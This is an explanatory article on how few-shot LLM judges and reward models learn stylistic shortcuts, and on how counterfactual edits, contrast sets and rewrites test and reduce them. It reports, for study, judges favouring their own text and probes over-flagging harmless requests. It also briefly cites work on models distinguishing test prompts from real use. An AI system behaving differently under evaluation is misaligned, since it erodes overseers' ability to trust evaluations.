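# Reducing shortcut learning in judges trained on few labels: counterfactual edits, human rationales, balanced examples and ensembles

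## How can a judge trained on a few labels come to reward wording?

In machine learning, a judge is a model that scores a text, or picks the better of two, in place of a human rater. Most judges today are large language models, as are the systems that write many of the texts they score. Researchers and companies use judges to compare chatbots and to produce preference data for training new models.

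Many users want a judge to apply their own standard. A hospital has its own idea of good advice to patients, and a school has its own idea of a good essay. Users usually convey such a standard by labelling examples, and since a person has to read each one, there may be only a few dozen. A judge that learns from so few examples is a few-shot judge. A small set of labelled texts fits many standards. Some concern content (what a text claims and argues), and others concern style (its wording, length, format and familiarity). Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training examples but is not what the label is about.

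Suppose an ethics teacher wants a judge for answers to moral dilemmas, such as whether a nurse may lie to a dying man about his son. She reads 20 answers and approves the ten that weigh the interests of everyone the choice affects. Eight of those ten use short sentences and familiar words, but only three of the rejected answers do. Approving every answer written this way would therefore give the right verdict on 15 of the 20 (eight approved and seven rejected). Her own standard gives the right verdict on all 20, but a machine can count words far more easily than it can tell whether an argument has left somebody out. A judge that learns to reward this wording will approve a callous answer in plain words and reject a careful one full of subordinate clauses.

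### How a judge learns from labels

The quickest method is to paste the 20 answers and her verdicts into the prompt, the text a language model reads before it responds. The model then applies the pattern to a new answer without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is also open to shortcuts. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) found that GPT-3 generally relied on shallow lexical features in sentence-pair tasks when two features fitted the examples equally well.

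Alternatively, she can ignore the model's answers and train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers with which each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or a piece of one). The most common kind of probe computes a weighted sum, θ·a, where a holds the activations for the text and θ holds one weight for each. Training sets only θ. Because the large model has already processed the text, a probe can work from very few labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam from one to ten spam emails, using the activations of Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google. Adding 1,750 ordinary emails to the spam, instead of an equally small number, raised the AUC by 0.045 on average for the five best probes. (AUC is the probability that a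 classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) On text messages, which the probes had not been trained on, the gain shrank to 0.012, and the share of spam they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell slightly. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam. Doubling the number of examples this way helped, but performance dropped at ten or twenty times the original number. They suspect that the probes had begun to fit the style of the machine-written emails.

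Fine-tuning continues training the model itself on the new labels. It can update all the model's weights or, with LoRA, only a small set of added weights. A reward model is usually a fine-tuned judge. Developers train it on preference pairs (two responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled), and it gives each response a numerical score.

Researchers have not settled which method makes the best use of scarce labels. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) used the same 3,349 human labels to train a 41-parameter probe and to fully fine-tune a 23.6-billion-parameter model. On 590 held-out comparisons, the probe agreed with people 75.3% of the time and the fine-tuned model 65.9%, down from 70.0% before fine-tuning. However, they had not tuned the fine-tuning recipe, and in a separate comparison with equal labels, LoRA beat the probe, 72.4% to 63.4%.

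### The two tasks behind most of the evidence

Few experiments on shortcuts use moral dilemmas or judges. Most use classifiers on one of two older tasks, usually with hundreds or thousands of labels.

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. The standard dataset is 50,000 film reviews from IMDb. A typical shortcut is judging by genre. If reviewers in the sample happened to dislike horror films, the word "horror" predicts an unfavourable review in that sample, although plenty of people praise horror films.

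Natural language inference gives the model two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and asks how they relate. If the premise is "Students are inside of a lecture hall", the hypothesis that the students are indoors follows from it (entailment), and the hypothesis that they are on the soccer field conflicts with it (contradiction). A hypothesis that the premise neither supports nor rules out is neutral. The standard dataset, SNLI, has a well-known flaw in that a classifier can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained a small network on only the hypotheses, and it got 69% right when it should have done no better than one in three. It could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits, such as using a negation when they needed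 a contradiction.

In both tasks, as in judging, the label depends on what the text means. But neither task involves rating how good an answer is, so results on them apply to the teacher's problem only by analogy.

### Why few labels invite shortcuts

Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no features of an answer that are unrelated to the teacher's standard, such as whether it contains a question mark, opens with "I" or mentions a family. Each feature is present in any given answer with probability one half, independently of her verdict.

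With eight labelled answers, four approved and four rejected, the chance that a given feature matches all eight verdicts is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. The chance that it appears in all the answers she rejected and none she approved is the same. The chance of one or the other is therefore 1 in 128, so about 8 of the 1,000 irrelevant features separate good answers from bad perfectly.

With 20 labels, the chance that a feature matches or mirrors every verdict falls to 2/2²⁰, about 1 in 524,000, so almost certainly no feature does. But a judge can still learn a shortcut that fits the labels imperfectly. Of the 1,048,576 possible patterns, 21,700 (2.07%) agree with at least 15 of the 20 verdicts. Including those that disagree with at least 15 raises the share to 4.14%, or about 41 features in 1,000. The sentence rule, which agrees with 15 of 20, is one such feature.

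| Labels | Irrelevant features (of 1,000) that match or mirror every label | That agree or disagree with at least three quarters of them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.8 | 289 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 41 |
| 40 | under 0.001 | 2.2 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

Real features are messier than coin flips and can be more misleading. A word that turns up in only three of the 20 answers has a 21% chance of appearing only in answers with the same label. A probe also has thousands of activations to combine, rather than 1,000 separate yes/no features. When there are more activations than texts, some weighted sum will almost always reproduce any set of labels, even random ones, so the teacher can't learn anything from a perfect score on the training examples.

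Chance correlations of this kind weaken as labels accumulate, as the bottom row of the table shows, but a correlation in the source of the texts persists. Suppose the teacher's answers come from students, some of whom took a course that taught both careful argument and plain prose. Plain sentences would then correlate with approval because the two share a cause. Kaushik and colleagues call this a spurious association, because changing the sentences would not change the verdict. Another 1,000 answers from the same students would show the same correlation.

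Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, put this into a formula. They start from an unbiased supply of texts, in which a feature goes with each of two labels half the time. Whoever builds the dataset discards a text with probability r whenever the feature appears with the negative label. Of the texts with the feature, all the positive ones survive but only a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones, so the share of positives among them becomes

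1 / (2 − r).

The value of 1/(2 − r) is one half when r = 0 and two thirds when r = 0.5. It does not depend on the number of texts, so collecting more data reduces the random scatter around it but does not change it. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as an approximation of how human bias affects a dataset, whatever the psychology behind that bias, and not as a literal description of how people build datasets.

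The teacher cannot tell from 20 answers whether the correlation comes from the source or from chance. She approved eight of the eleven answers in plain prose, or 73%, which is what r = 0.625 would produce. But a fair coin also gives eight or more heads in eleven tosses 11% of the time. She would need more labels to distinguish the two explanations, and if the source were at fault, those labels would help her identify the problem but would not remove it.

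Large datasets are full of correlations between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues tested the 28,000 words in SNLI and found many more correlated with a label than earlier work had suggested, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which appear disproportionately with the neutral label. Models learn these correlations. When the researchers fed single words to ALBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on SNLI, its average probability for entailment was 14.7 points higher for strongly correlated words than for weakly correlated ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) links reward models' stylistic preferences to imbalances in their training data, such as a surplus of lists among the preferred responses.

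### Why the easier rule tends to win

The sentence rule is right on 15 answers and the teacher's rule on 20, but a learner may still adopt the sentence rule, even with plenty of labels. The best-known evidence for this is in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to arrive at simple rules. Before this paper, people had mostly cited it as the reason neural networks generalise well.

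Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece, because positive examples lie on one side of a point and negative examples on the other. In what they call a slab feature, the two classes occupy alternating bands, so a feature with five bands needs four pieces. They built datasets in which one linear feature and many five-band features each predicted the label perfectly, trained networks on them, and then scrambled some of the features at test time. Scrambling the linear feature reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling all the five-band features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them.

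In a harsher version, the linear feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of several seven-band features predicted it 100% of the time. The networks relied on the linear feature alone and stayed at about 95% accuracy, even though they could use the banded features to reach 100% when the data lacked the linear one. Shah and colleagues also trained image classifiers on 50,000 pictures, each with a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph of a vehicle, zero with cars and one with trucks. The classifiers relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle.

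The "simple" in "simplicity bias" describes the rule a judge learns, not the prose it rewards. The bias makes sentence length an easy feature for a judge to rely on, but it doesn't favor short sentences. If the teacher's approved answers had happened to be long-winded, the judge could just as easily have learned to reward long-windedness.

These results come from networks trained from scratch on artificial data, with far more than 20 examples. A language model has already learned a great deal before it sees the teacher's labels, so the number of cuts in a boundary is no longer the right measure of how easy a feature is to learn. Lovering and colleagues (2021) proposed a better measure, based on how readily the feature can be extracted from the model after its initial training. Together with the amount of evidence in the new examples, this predicts how much the feature will influence the model's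 decisions. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models that learn from rewards. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, have a simplicity bias. It lists stylistic cues and fixed phrases among the easy features that let a model predict a text without understanding much of it.

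Probes show the problem most directly, because they have few parameters and must rely on information that is easy to read from the activations. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), probes used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify prompts as coming from a test or from ordinary use. When the format of the prompts tracked the label, the probes came close to 100% accuracy on format alone. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for detecting malicious requests wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

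A partial shortcut is probably more common, and Mukherjee and Sitaram measured one. They used the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, in which the worse answer is designed to look better. The verdicts of 50 open-weight judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance, while probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. But the shorter answer usually wins on this benchmark, and a classifier that knows only length gets about 80%. When they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6%, against 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels, so the probes lost nearly half of their advantage over chance. The remaining advantage may well come from content, though it could include style that the nine features do not measure.

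### A preference for probable text

So far the judge has had no leaning of its own. Language models do have one, and it bears on the word "familiar" in the teacher's example. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and perplexity summarises how well it predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ),

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Since the formula averages over tokens, a short text does not get a low score for being short. Stock phrases and expected turns bring it down.

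Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, investigated why judges favour their own answers. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. The researchers then sorted response pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose each side. Four of the six older open models they tested favoured the lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did, as did the newer Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written the response itself. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference is fundamentally a preference for familiar text. They could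 not compute perplexities for GPT-4, the most biased judge in the study, so this explanation of its bias is inferred from results on weaker judges.

Later work still finds the effect, but a smaller one. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between an English answer and one in another language. The judge's preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to roughly 9% to 16% of the variation, and a bias between languages remained when perplexity was equal. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied judges that check criteria separately. Self-preference was weaker there than in head-to-head comparisons, but it persisted even when a program could check every criterion, such as whether an answer avoids commas.

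In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate. They had four families of open models judge text written by all four, for 9,312 judgements. Each family's text got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Judges also found text from their own family much easier to predict, with a perplexity of roughly 2, compared with 4 for text from other families. With quality, length and other differences held constant, a text's odds of winning were about 1.35 times as high when its writer and judge shared a family. Also controlling for the probability the judge assigned to each text reduced this ratio to about 1.12 and the underlying coefficient by 61%. Awuni and colleagues treat the reduction as a description, not as proof that probability causes the preference.

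Familiarity has a moderate effect and accounts for only part of any judge's bias. But unlike the sentence rule, it can bias a judge without any labels. If the teacher approves answers to which the model already assigns high probability, her 20 labels strengthen the judge's existing preference.

### When a feature is a shortcut and when it is content

Whether sentence length is a shortcut depends on what the teacher wants from an answer. If she had wanted answers a ten-year-old could follow, short and familiar sentences would be a large part of what she was labelling, and a judge that ignored them would judge badly.

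Gardner and colleagues discuss the word "amazing" in film reviews. It is a useful clue if the goal is only to sort reviews, but it is misleading if the goal is a model that understands how people express opinions, because "amazing" also occurs in sarcastic and negated statements. They take the strict view that in language understanding no single feature should carry any information about the label, so they count every such correlation as spurious.

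That view puts "amazing" and "not" in the same class as an irrelevant word like "horror", and others have objected. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes necessary features from sufficient ones. A feature is necessary in a given text to the extent that changing it would change the label. It is sufficient for a label to the extent that adding it to texts with other labels would give them that label. In "the film was not good", "not" is necessary because removing it flips the verdict. It is not sufficient, because adding "not" to a review at random does not reliably make the review negative. "Horror" is neither necessary nor sufficient, so a judge can safely ignore it, but a judge that ignores "not" will misread negated sentences.

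Correlation doesn't reliably reveal this difference. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) points out that a feature may predict the label even if changing that feature would leave the label the same. The label may also depend on a feature that doesn't predict it on its own. For example, if "not bad" is as common in a set of reviews as "not good", counting the word "not" doesn't help predict whether a review is positive, yet deleting it reverses the meaning of every one of those sentences. So no statistic computed from the teacher's 20 answers can determine what counts as style. She has to specify that from her own understanding of the standard, and the methods differ in how she does it.

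She can add counterfactual edits, which are minimal changes to an answer that reverse her verdict without making the prose plainer or heavier. She can give her reasons, by marking the words that decided her verdict or writing an explanation, so that the judge learns from more than a yes or no. She can choose the 20 answers so that plain prose is equally common among the answers she approves and rejects. Or she can combine several judges, hoping that they have learned different shortcuts and that their errors cancel out.

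## How can one tell whether a judge is responding to content or wording?

A judge's agreement with the teacher on new answers can't alone show whether it has learned a shortcut. Suppose she labels 200 more answers from the same students and approves half, and that, as before, 80% of the answers she approves and 30% of those she rejects are in plain prose. A judge that only applies the sentence rule gets 75% right. A judge that goes by content on half the answers and applies the sentence rule to the rest gets 87.5%, the same score as a judge that always goes by content but errs at random on one answer in eight.

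The teacher could test each judge on the 50 answers that break the pattern (20 in heavy prose that she approved and 30 in plain prose that she rejected). The half-attentive judge would get about 50% of these right, compared with 87.5% for the careless one. But this test only works for a style she has thought to count, and the unusual answers may differ in other ways. Perhaps the heavy prose comes mostly from older students, who also argue differently.

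Testing a judge on more answers from the same source doesn't show whether it is responding to content or wording, because the new answers have the same gaps. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from SNLI, where the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment examples in either the training set or the test set. A model that treats "cat" as evidence against entailment therefore loses no accuracy on the test set.

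### Changing one thing at a time

A better test is to edit the answers. For example, the teacher approved this plain answer: "She may say his son is on the way, because it will comfort him. But she should tell the son, who has to live with the lie." A counterfactual edit changes the second sentence to "And she need not tell the son, who has no say in the lie." The prose is as plain as before, but the answer now dismisses the son's interests, so the judge's verdict should change. A style edit makes the prose heavier but keeps the argument, so the verdict should stay the same: "It is permissible for the nurse to inform the patient that his son is en route, in view of the comfort this affords him, provided that she subsequently discloses the deception to the son, upon whom its consequences will fall."

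A judge can pass either test and fail the other:

| What the judge approves | Original | Son dismissed, plain prose | Son considered, heavy prose | Content test | Style test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that consider everyone | approve | reject | approve | pass | pass |
| Plain prose | approve | approve | reject | fail | fail |
| Everything | approve | approve | approve | fail | pass |
| Plain prose that considers everyone | approve | reject | reject | pass | fail |

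The judge in the bottom row is the most worrying. It has learned the teacher's standard but also applies an extra requirement, and it would still score perfectly on a test made only of counterfactual edits.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used a style test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, a phrase that contains a negation but does not affect the label. Models trained on counterfactual edits did worse on this test than models trained on ordinary examples.

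*RM-Bench* (2024) combines the two tests for reward models. For each of about 1,330 prompts, it has a correct and a subtly wrong response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown headings, lists and bold type. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. *AdaJudge* (2026) explains that "easy" accuracy covers the three in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, "normal" the three in which the styles match, and "hard" the three in which the correct response is plainer. A reward model that scored responses only by how elaborate they were would get 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones, so the gap between the two is more informative than their average.

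A third approach is to test the judge out of distribution, on texts from another source, such as answers from a different school. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) use this test alongside edited texts and artificial sentences built from templates. The test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new texts. A judge that rewards plain prose, for example, will do just as well at the other school if plain prose and careful argument go together there too.

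### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues call a test item together with its edited neighbours a contrast set. They recommend that the people who designed the dataset write the edits, usually so as to change the label, and that they do so without watching how a model responds. Otherwise the edits end up targeting the quirks of that one model. The score is contrast consistency:

consistency = (1/N) Σ 1[the model is right on item i and on every edit of it],

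where N is the number of sets and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With two labels and one edit per item, random guessing gives 25%. A judge that follows the sentence rule gets 0% if the edits leave the sentences as plain as they were, because it gives both versions the same verdict. The same judge scored 75% on held-out answers.

Experts wrote contrast sets for ten existing datasets. On film reviews, BERT, a small language model from 2018, had 93.8% accuracy on the original test set and 84.2% on 488 reviews edited to reverse the correct label. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it labelled both versions correctly, was 77.8%. If the model did about as well on these 488 originals as on the full test set, that is about the lowest consistency the two accuracies allow (93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0), so it almost never got both versions wrong. When it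 failed, it nearly always gave both versions the same label, as a model relying on a shortcut would. People scored 94.3% on a sample of originals and 93.9% on the edits, so the edited reviews were not simply harder.

Another of the ten tasks, closer to the teacher's, is to classify whether an argument supports or opposes a claim, such as that schools should require uniforms. The score of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fell from 90.3% to 85.7%, with a consistency of 78.8%. Other tasks showed much larger drops. The score of a model that answers questions about numbers in a passage fell from 79.9 to 54.2 out of 100.

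### Skew and miscalibration

Many judges compare two responses and never give a verdict on one alone. For these, Bharadwaj and colleagues build pairs in which one response, R′, has more of some style feature than the other, R, and the content is meant to be the same. They compute two rates from the judge's scores s:

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[s(R′ᵢ) > s(Rᵢ)]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[s(R′ᵢ) > s(Rᵢ)] − 1[people prefer R′ᵢ] |

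The study used 100 pairs of responses for each of five features, including length and jargon. Skew is how often the judge prefers the response with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often the judge disagrees with the majority vote of three human raters.

Say that the feature is length, and that the judge and the raters divide 100 pairs like this:

| | People prefer the longer | People prefer the shorter |
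|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the longer | 30 | 30 |
| Judge prefers the shorter | 10 | 30 |

The judge's skew is 60% and the human skew is 40%. Miscalibration is also 40%, because the judge alone prefers the longer response in 30 pairs and the raters alone prefer it in 10. The judge's skew should match the human rate rather than 50%, because padding sometimes makes an answer worse and sometimes adds a useful clarification. But a judge can match the human rate and still disagree with the raters on most pairs. If a second judge preferred the longer response in 40 pairs, and the raters agreed on only ten of those, its skew would equal the human skew but its miscalibration would be 60%.

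### Rewriting twice

Writing hundreds of style edits by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to write them. But the model also corrects spelling, smooths the grammar and adds phrases of its own, and the judge may respond to any of these changes.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting every text twice. To measure the effect of heavy prose on an answer that already has it, they would have the model make the answer plain, then make the plain version heavy again, and compare the judge's scores for the two rewrites. The original drops out of the comparison. Both remaining texts have been through the rewriter, so traces of rewriting should cancel. With Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of y that has the feature, Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it, and R for the judge's score, the effect is

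R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the feature, and

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not.

The average over many texts estimates how much the feature itself moves the score.

The researchers tested the double-rewrite method on a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. A reward model gave one misspelled review beginning with "It" a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with "Great" and also corrected the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o changed the rewrite to begin with "It" again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more misleading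 as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

On several leading reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short responses gave a much larger estimate of the effect of length than RATE did. Some of the "length bias" reported in the literature may therefore come from other differences between long and short responses.

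The rewriter's side effects cancel only if they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. The first condition could easily fail for moral arguments. A rewriter might drop qualifications when it simplifies an answer and add new ones when it makes the prose formal. A second rewrite would not remove the resulting difference in content.

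### Tests of moral judgement

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, the best-known collection of near-identical moral scenarios, with more than 130,000 examples. It covers justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. It leaves out real dilemmas and includes only examples on which most annotators agreed. In one justice task, a crowd worker writes four claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z", two reasonable and two not, that differ by only a few words. A model gets credit only if it classifies all four correctly, so guessing succeeds 1/2⁴, or 6.3%, of the time.

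GPT-3, with 32 labelled examples in its prompt, scored 15.2% on justice, and the best fine-tuned model scored 59.9%. If each model's errors were independent, these scores would correspond to about 62% and 88% accuracy on single claims, so both models would have looked much more competent if they had been scored that way.

Hendrycks and colleagues also built a hard test set from the examples that two small models found most difficult. On everyday morality, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.5% on the ordinary test to 48.7% on the hard one, slightly below chance. Part of that drop reflects the selection, since the hardest examples include some that are odd or mislabelled. But irrelevant details did affect BERT's judgement. For a sentence about urging a woman to be sterilised, the model's probability of clear wrongdoing was 55% when she was named Lauren and 46% when she was named Ruth.

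More recent models can still miss a change of content. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short moral scenarios and greatly altered their meaning by changing a few letters or words. For example, a man who "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" now did it "to shave him". They asked 374 people to rate one version or the other from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to models with some rated examples in the prompt. People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all 30 scenarios, ratings of the two versions had a correlation of 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. Llama-3.1 70B did somewhat better, at 0.80. These models date from 2024, and some of the scenarios are bizarre. Even so, GPT-4o-mini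 was a few-shot judge, and a paraphrase test would have counted its stable ratings in its favour.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran the largest test that changes how a conflict is described but not the conflict itself. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit them. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edits and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict. Four other models then assigned blame. Surface edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%.

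Models sometimes give different verdicts on the same text, so these figures should be compared with a baseline. Three identical runs failed to agree on between 4% and 13% of posts, depending on the model, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond this noise. But their baseline overstates the noise, because it counts a post if any of three runs differs, whereas the flip rate compares a single run with the majority verdict. With two possible verdicts, one extra run would disagree with the majority only about one third to two thirds as often as the baseline suggests. For GPT-4.1 that means roughly 1% to 3%, against 7.3% after surface edits, so the edits probably did have an effect. The point-of-view result is well above any baseline, but a reader could fairly object that it is not purely about style, since who tells a story affects how far to trust it.

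Ordinary paraphrases seem to affect current models less. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), each of five recent models kept its verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrased scenarios. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 prompts about what to rescue first, such as a dog or a watercolour left in the rain. Two judges screened each paraphrase for changes in meaning. Paraphrasing did not reliably change how often any of the four models put the living creature first. However, this result compares averages, so flips in opposite directions would cancel out.

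The form of the question matters more. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each worded both as "They should" and as "They should not". When disagreement with "should not" was counted as support, four small open models supported the action 24% of the time under the positive wording and 77% under the negative. Commercial models were mostly steadier. This scoring exaggerates the effect because a model can reject a prohibition without endorsing the act. A comparison with human coding showed that it overcounted endorsements by 38%.

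Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models and found that a standard check can miss a bias. The check is to ask a model both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" and look for contradictory answers. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, seemed almost unbiased, scoring −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a yes/no question mixes a bias towards the word "yes" with a bias towards affirming whatever the question proposes. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model's bias towards affirming was 0.42, the largest of the ten.

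A judge that improves on one style test may not improve on another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training a model on moral arguments that it had scored itself cut the share of verdicts that flipped with the order of the options from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the share of cases in which the model accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%.

### How many pairs a test needs

If a judge prefers the heavier prose in 60 of 100 pairs, its true preference could be anywhere from negligible to more than two to one. The standard error of a proportion p from n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 50.4% to 69.6%.

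| Pairs | 95% interval around an observed 60% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 39% to 81% |
| 50 | 46% to 74% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% |

The formula doesn't work when a judge makes no errors, but the limit can be calculated exactly. A judge that keeps its verdict on all ten paraphrases could still have a true flip rate as high as 31%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no flips is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.5%. With no flips in 100 paraphrases, the upper limit is 3.6%.

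Detecting an improvement is harder. If a remedy lowers the preference for heavy prose from 60% to 50%, and the teacher measures each figure on a separate set of 100 pairs, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. She can reduce that margin by running both judges on the same 100 pairs and counting the verdicts that change. If 14 switch to the plainer answer and four switch to the heavier one, the difference is still 10 points, but the margin falls to about eight.

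These calculations treat the pairs as independent, but rewrites of the same answer are not. Five rewrites of each of 20 answers make 100 pairs, which provide little evidence about how the judge would treat a twenty-first answer. Huang reports 1.35 million trials but correctly calculates the error bars using the dilemma as the unit, and no comparison has more than 18 dilemmas.

### What the tests can miss

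These tests are reliable only if each edit changes just what it is meant to change. If a style edit drops a detail that matters to the verdict, the judge is right to change its verdict, but the test will record a failure. Catching this requires reading the edits. If a counterfactual edit also makes the prose clumsier, a judge that knows nothing about ethics may pass by preferring the better-written version. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks for this by training a classifier on style features alone and seeing whether it can tell the better responses from the worse. If it can, the content test is partly measuring style.

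People's preferences can also reflect presentation as well as content. In a sample of the data behind several popular reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Some of those lists may have been clearer and others may only have looked organised, but a judge that copied the annotators exactly would have zero miscalibration in both cases. The same problem arises if the teacher is the only rater, since she may like plain prose more than she realises. She can check by labelling some of the style edits herself weeks later, mixed in with other answers, and seeing whether her verdicts stay the same.

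Finally, a test covers only the edits somebody thought to make. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can show a model is wrong near a given example but cannot confirm that it is right. A judge that passes a test of edits to sentence length may still reward a confident tone, or answers that open by restating the question.

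## What do human-written counterfactual edits teach, and why are the results mixed?

Counterfactual edits can be used for training as well as testing. The ethics teacher would write a second version of each of her 20 answers, changing just enough to reverse her verdict, and train the judge on all 40 texts. Researchers call this counterfactually augmented data. The idea became popular after a 2019 paper by Kaushik and colleagues, who paid crowd workers to edit film reviews and sentence pairs. Training on the edits made models rely much less on irrelevant words. Later studies found that such training can also fail to improve a model's performance on new texts, or teach it a new shortcut.

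### The editing protocol

Kaushik and colleagues excluded the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. They asked two workers to edit each review so that the opposite label became correct, while keeping the review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Each edit took about five minutes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put sarcastic quotation marks around praise, or changed a statement that a film's world was fantastic to say that it was "supposed to be" fantastic.

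The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%. They kept one edit for each original, which gave them 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing. Two people editing the same review seldom changed the same words. Of the positions that either editor changed, both changed only 25.5% on average, and 16.2% in the longest reviews. So there are many ways to reverse a review, and any one editor uses only a few.

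For natural language inference, workers edited each premise-hypothesis pair to fit each of the two labels it did not have, once by changing only the hypothesis and once by changing only the premise. This gave four edited versions of each original pair. Other workers checked the new labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The resulting training set has about 8,300 pairs, including 1,670 originals.

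### Why unedited words stop predicting the label

If a review containing the word "horror" is negative, its edited version still contains "horror" but is positive. When every review is paired with such an edit, the word occurs equally often with both labels, so giving it weight doesn't help a model predict the label.

The same arithmetic applies to the teacher's answers, provided her edits leave the prose as plain or as heavy as it was:

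| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain originals | 8 | 3 |
| Edits of plain originals | 3 | 8 |
| Heavy originals | 2 | 7 |
| Edits of heavy originals | 7 | 2 |

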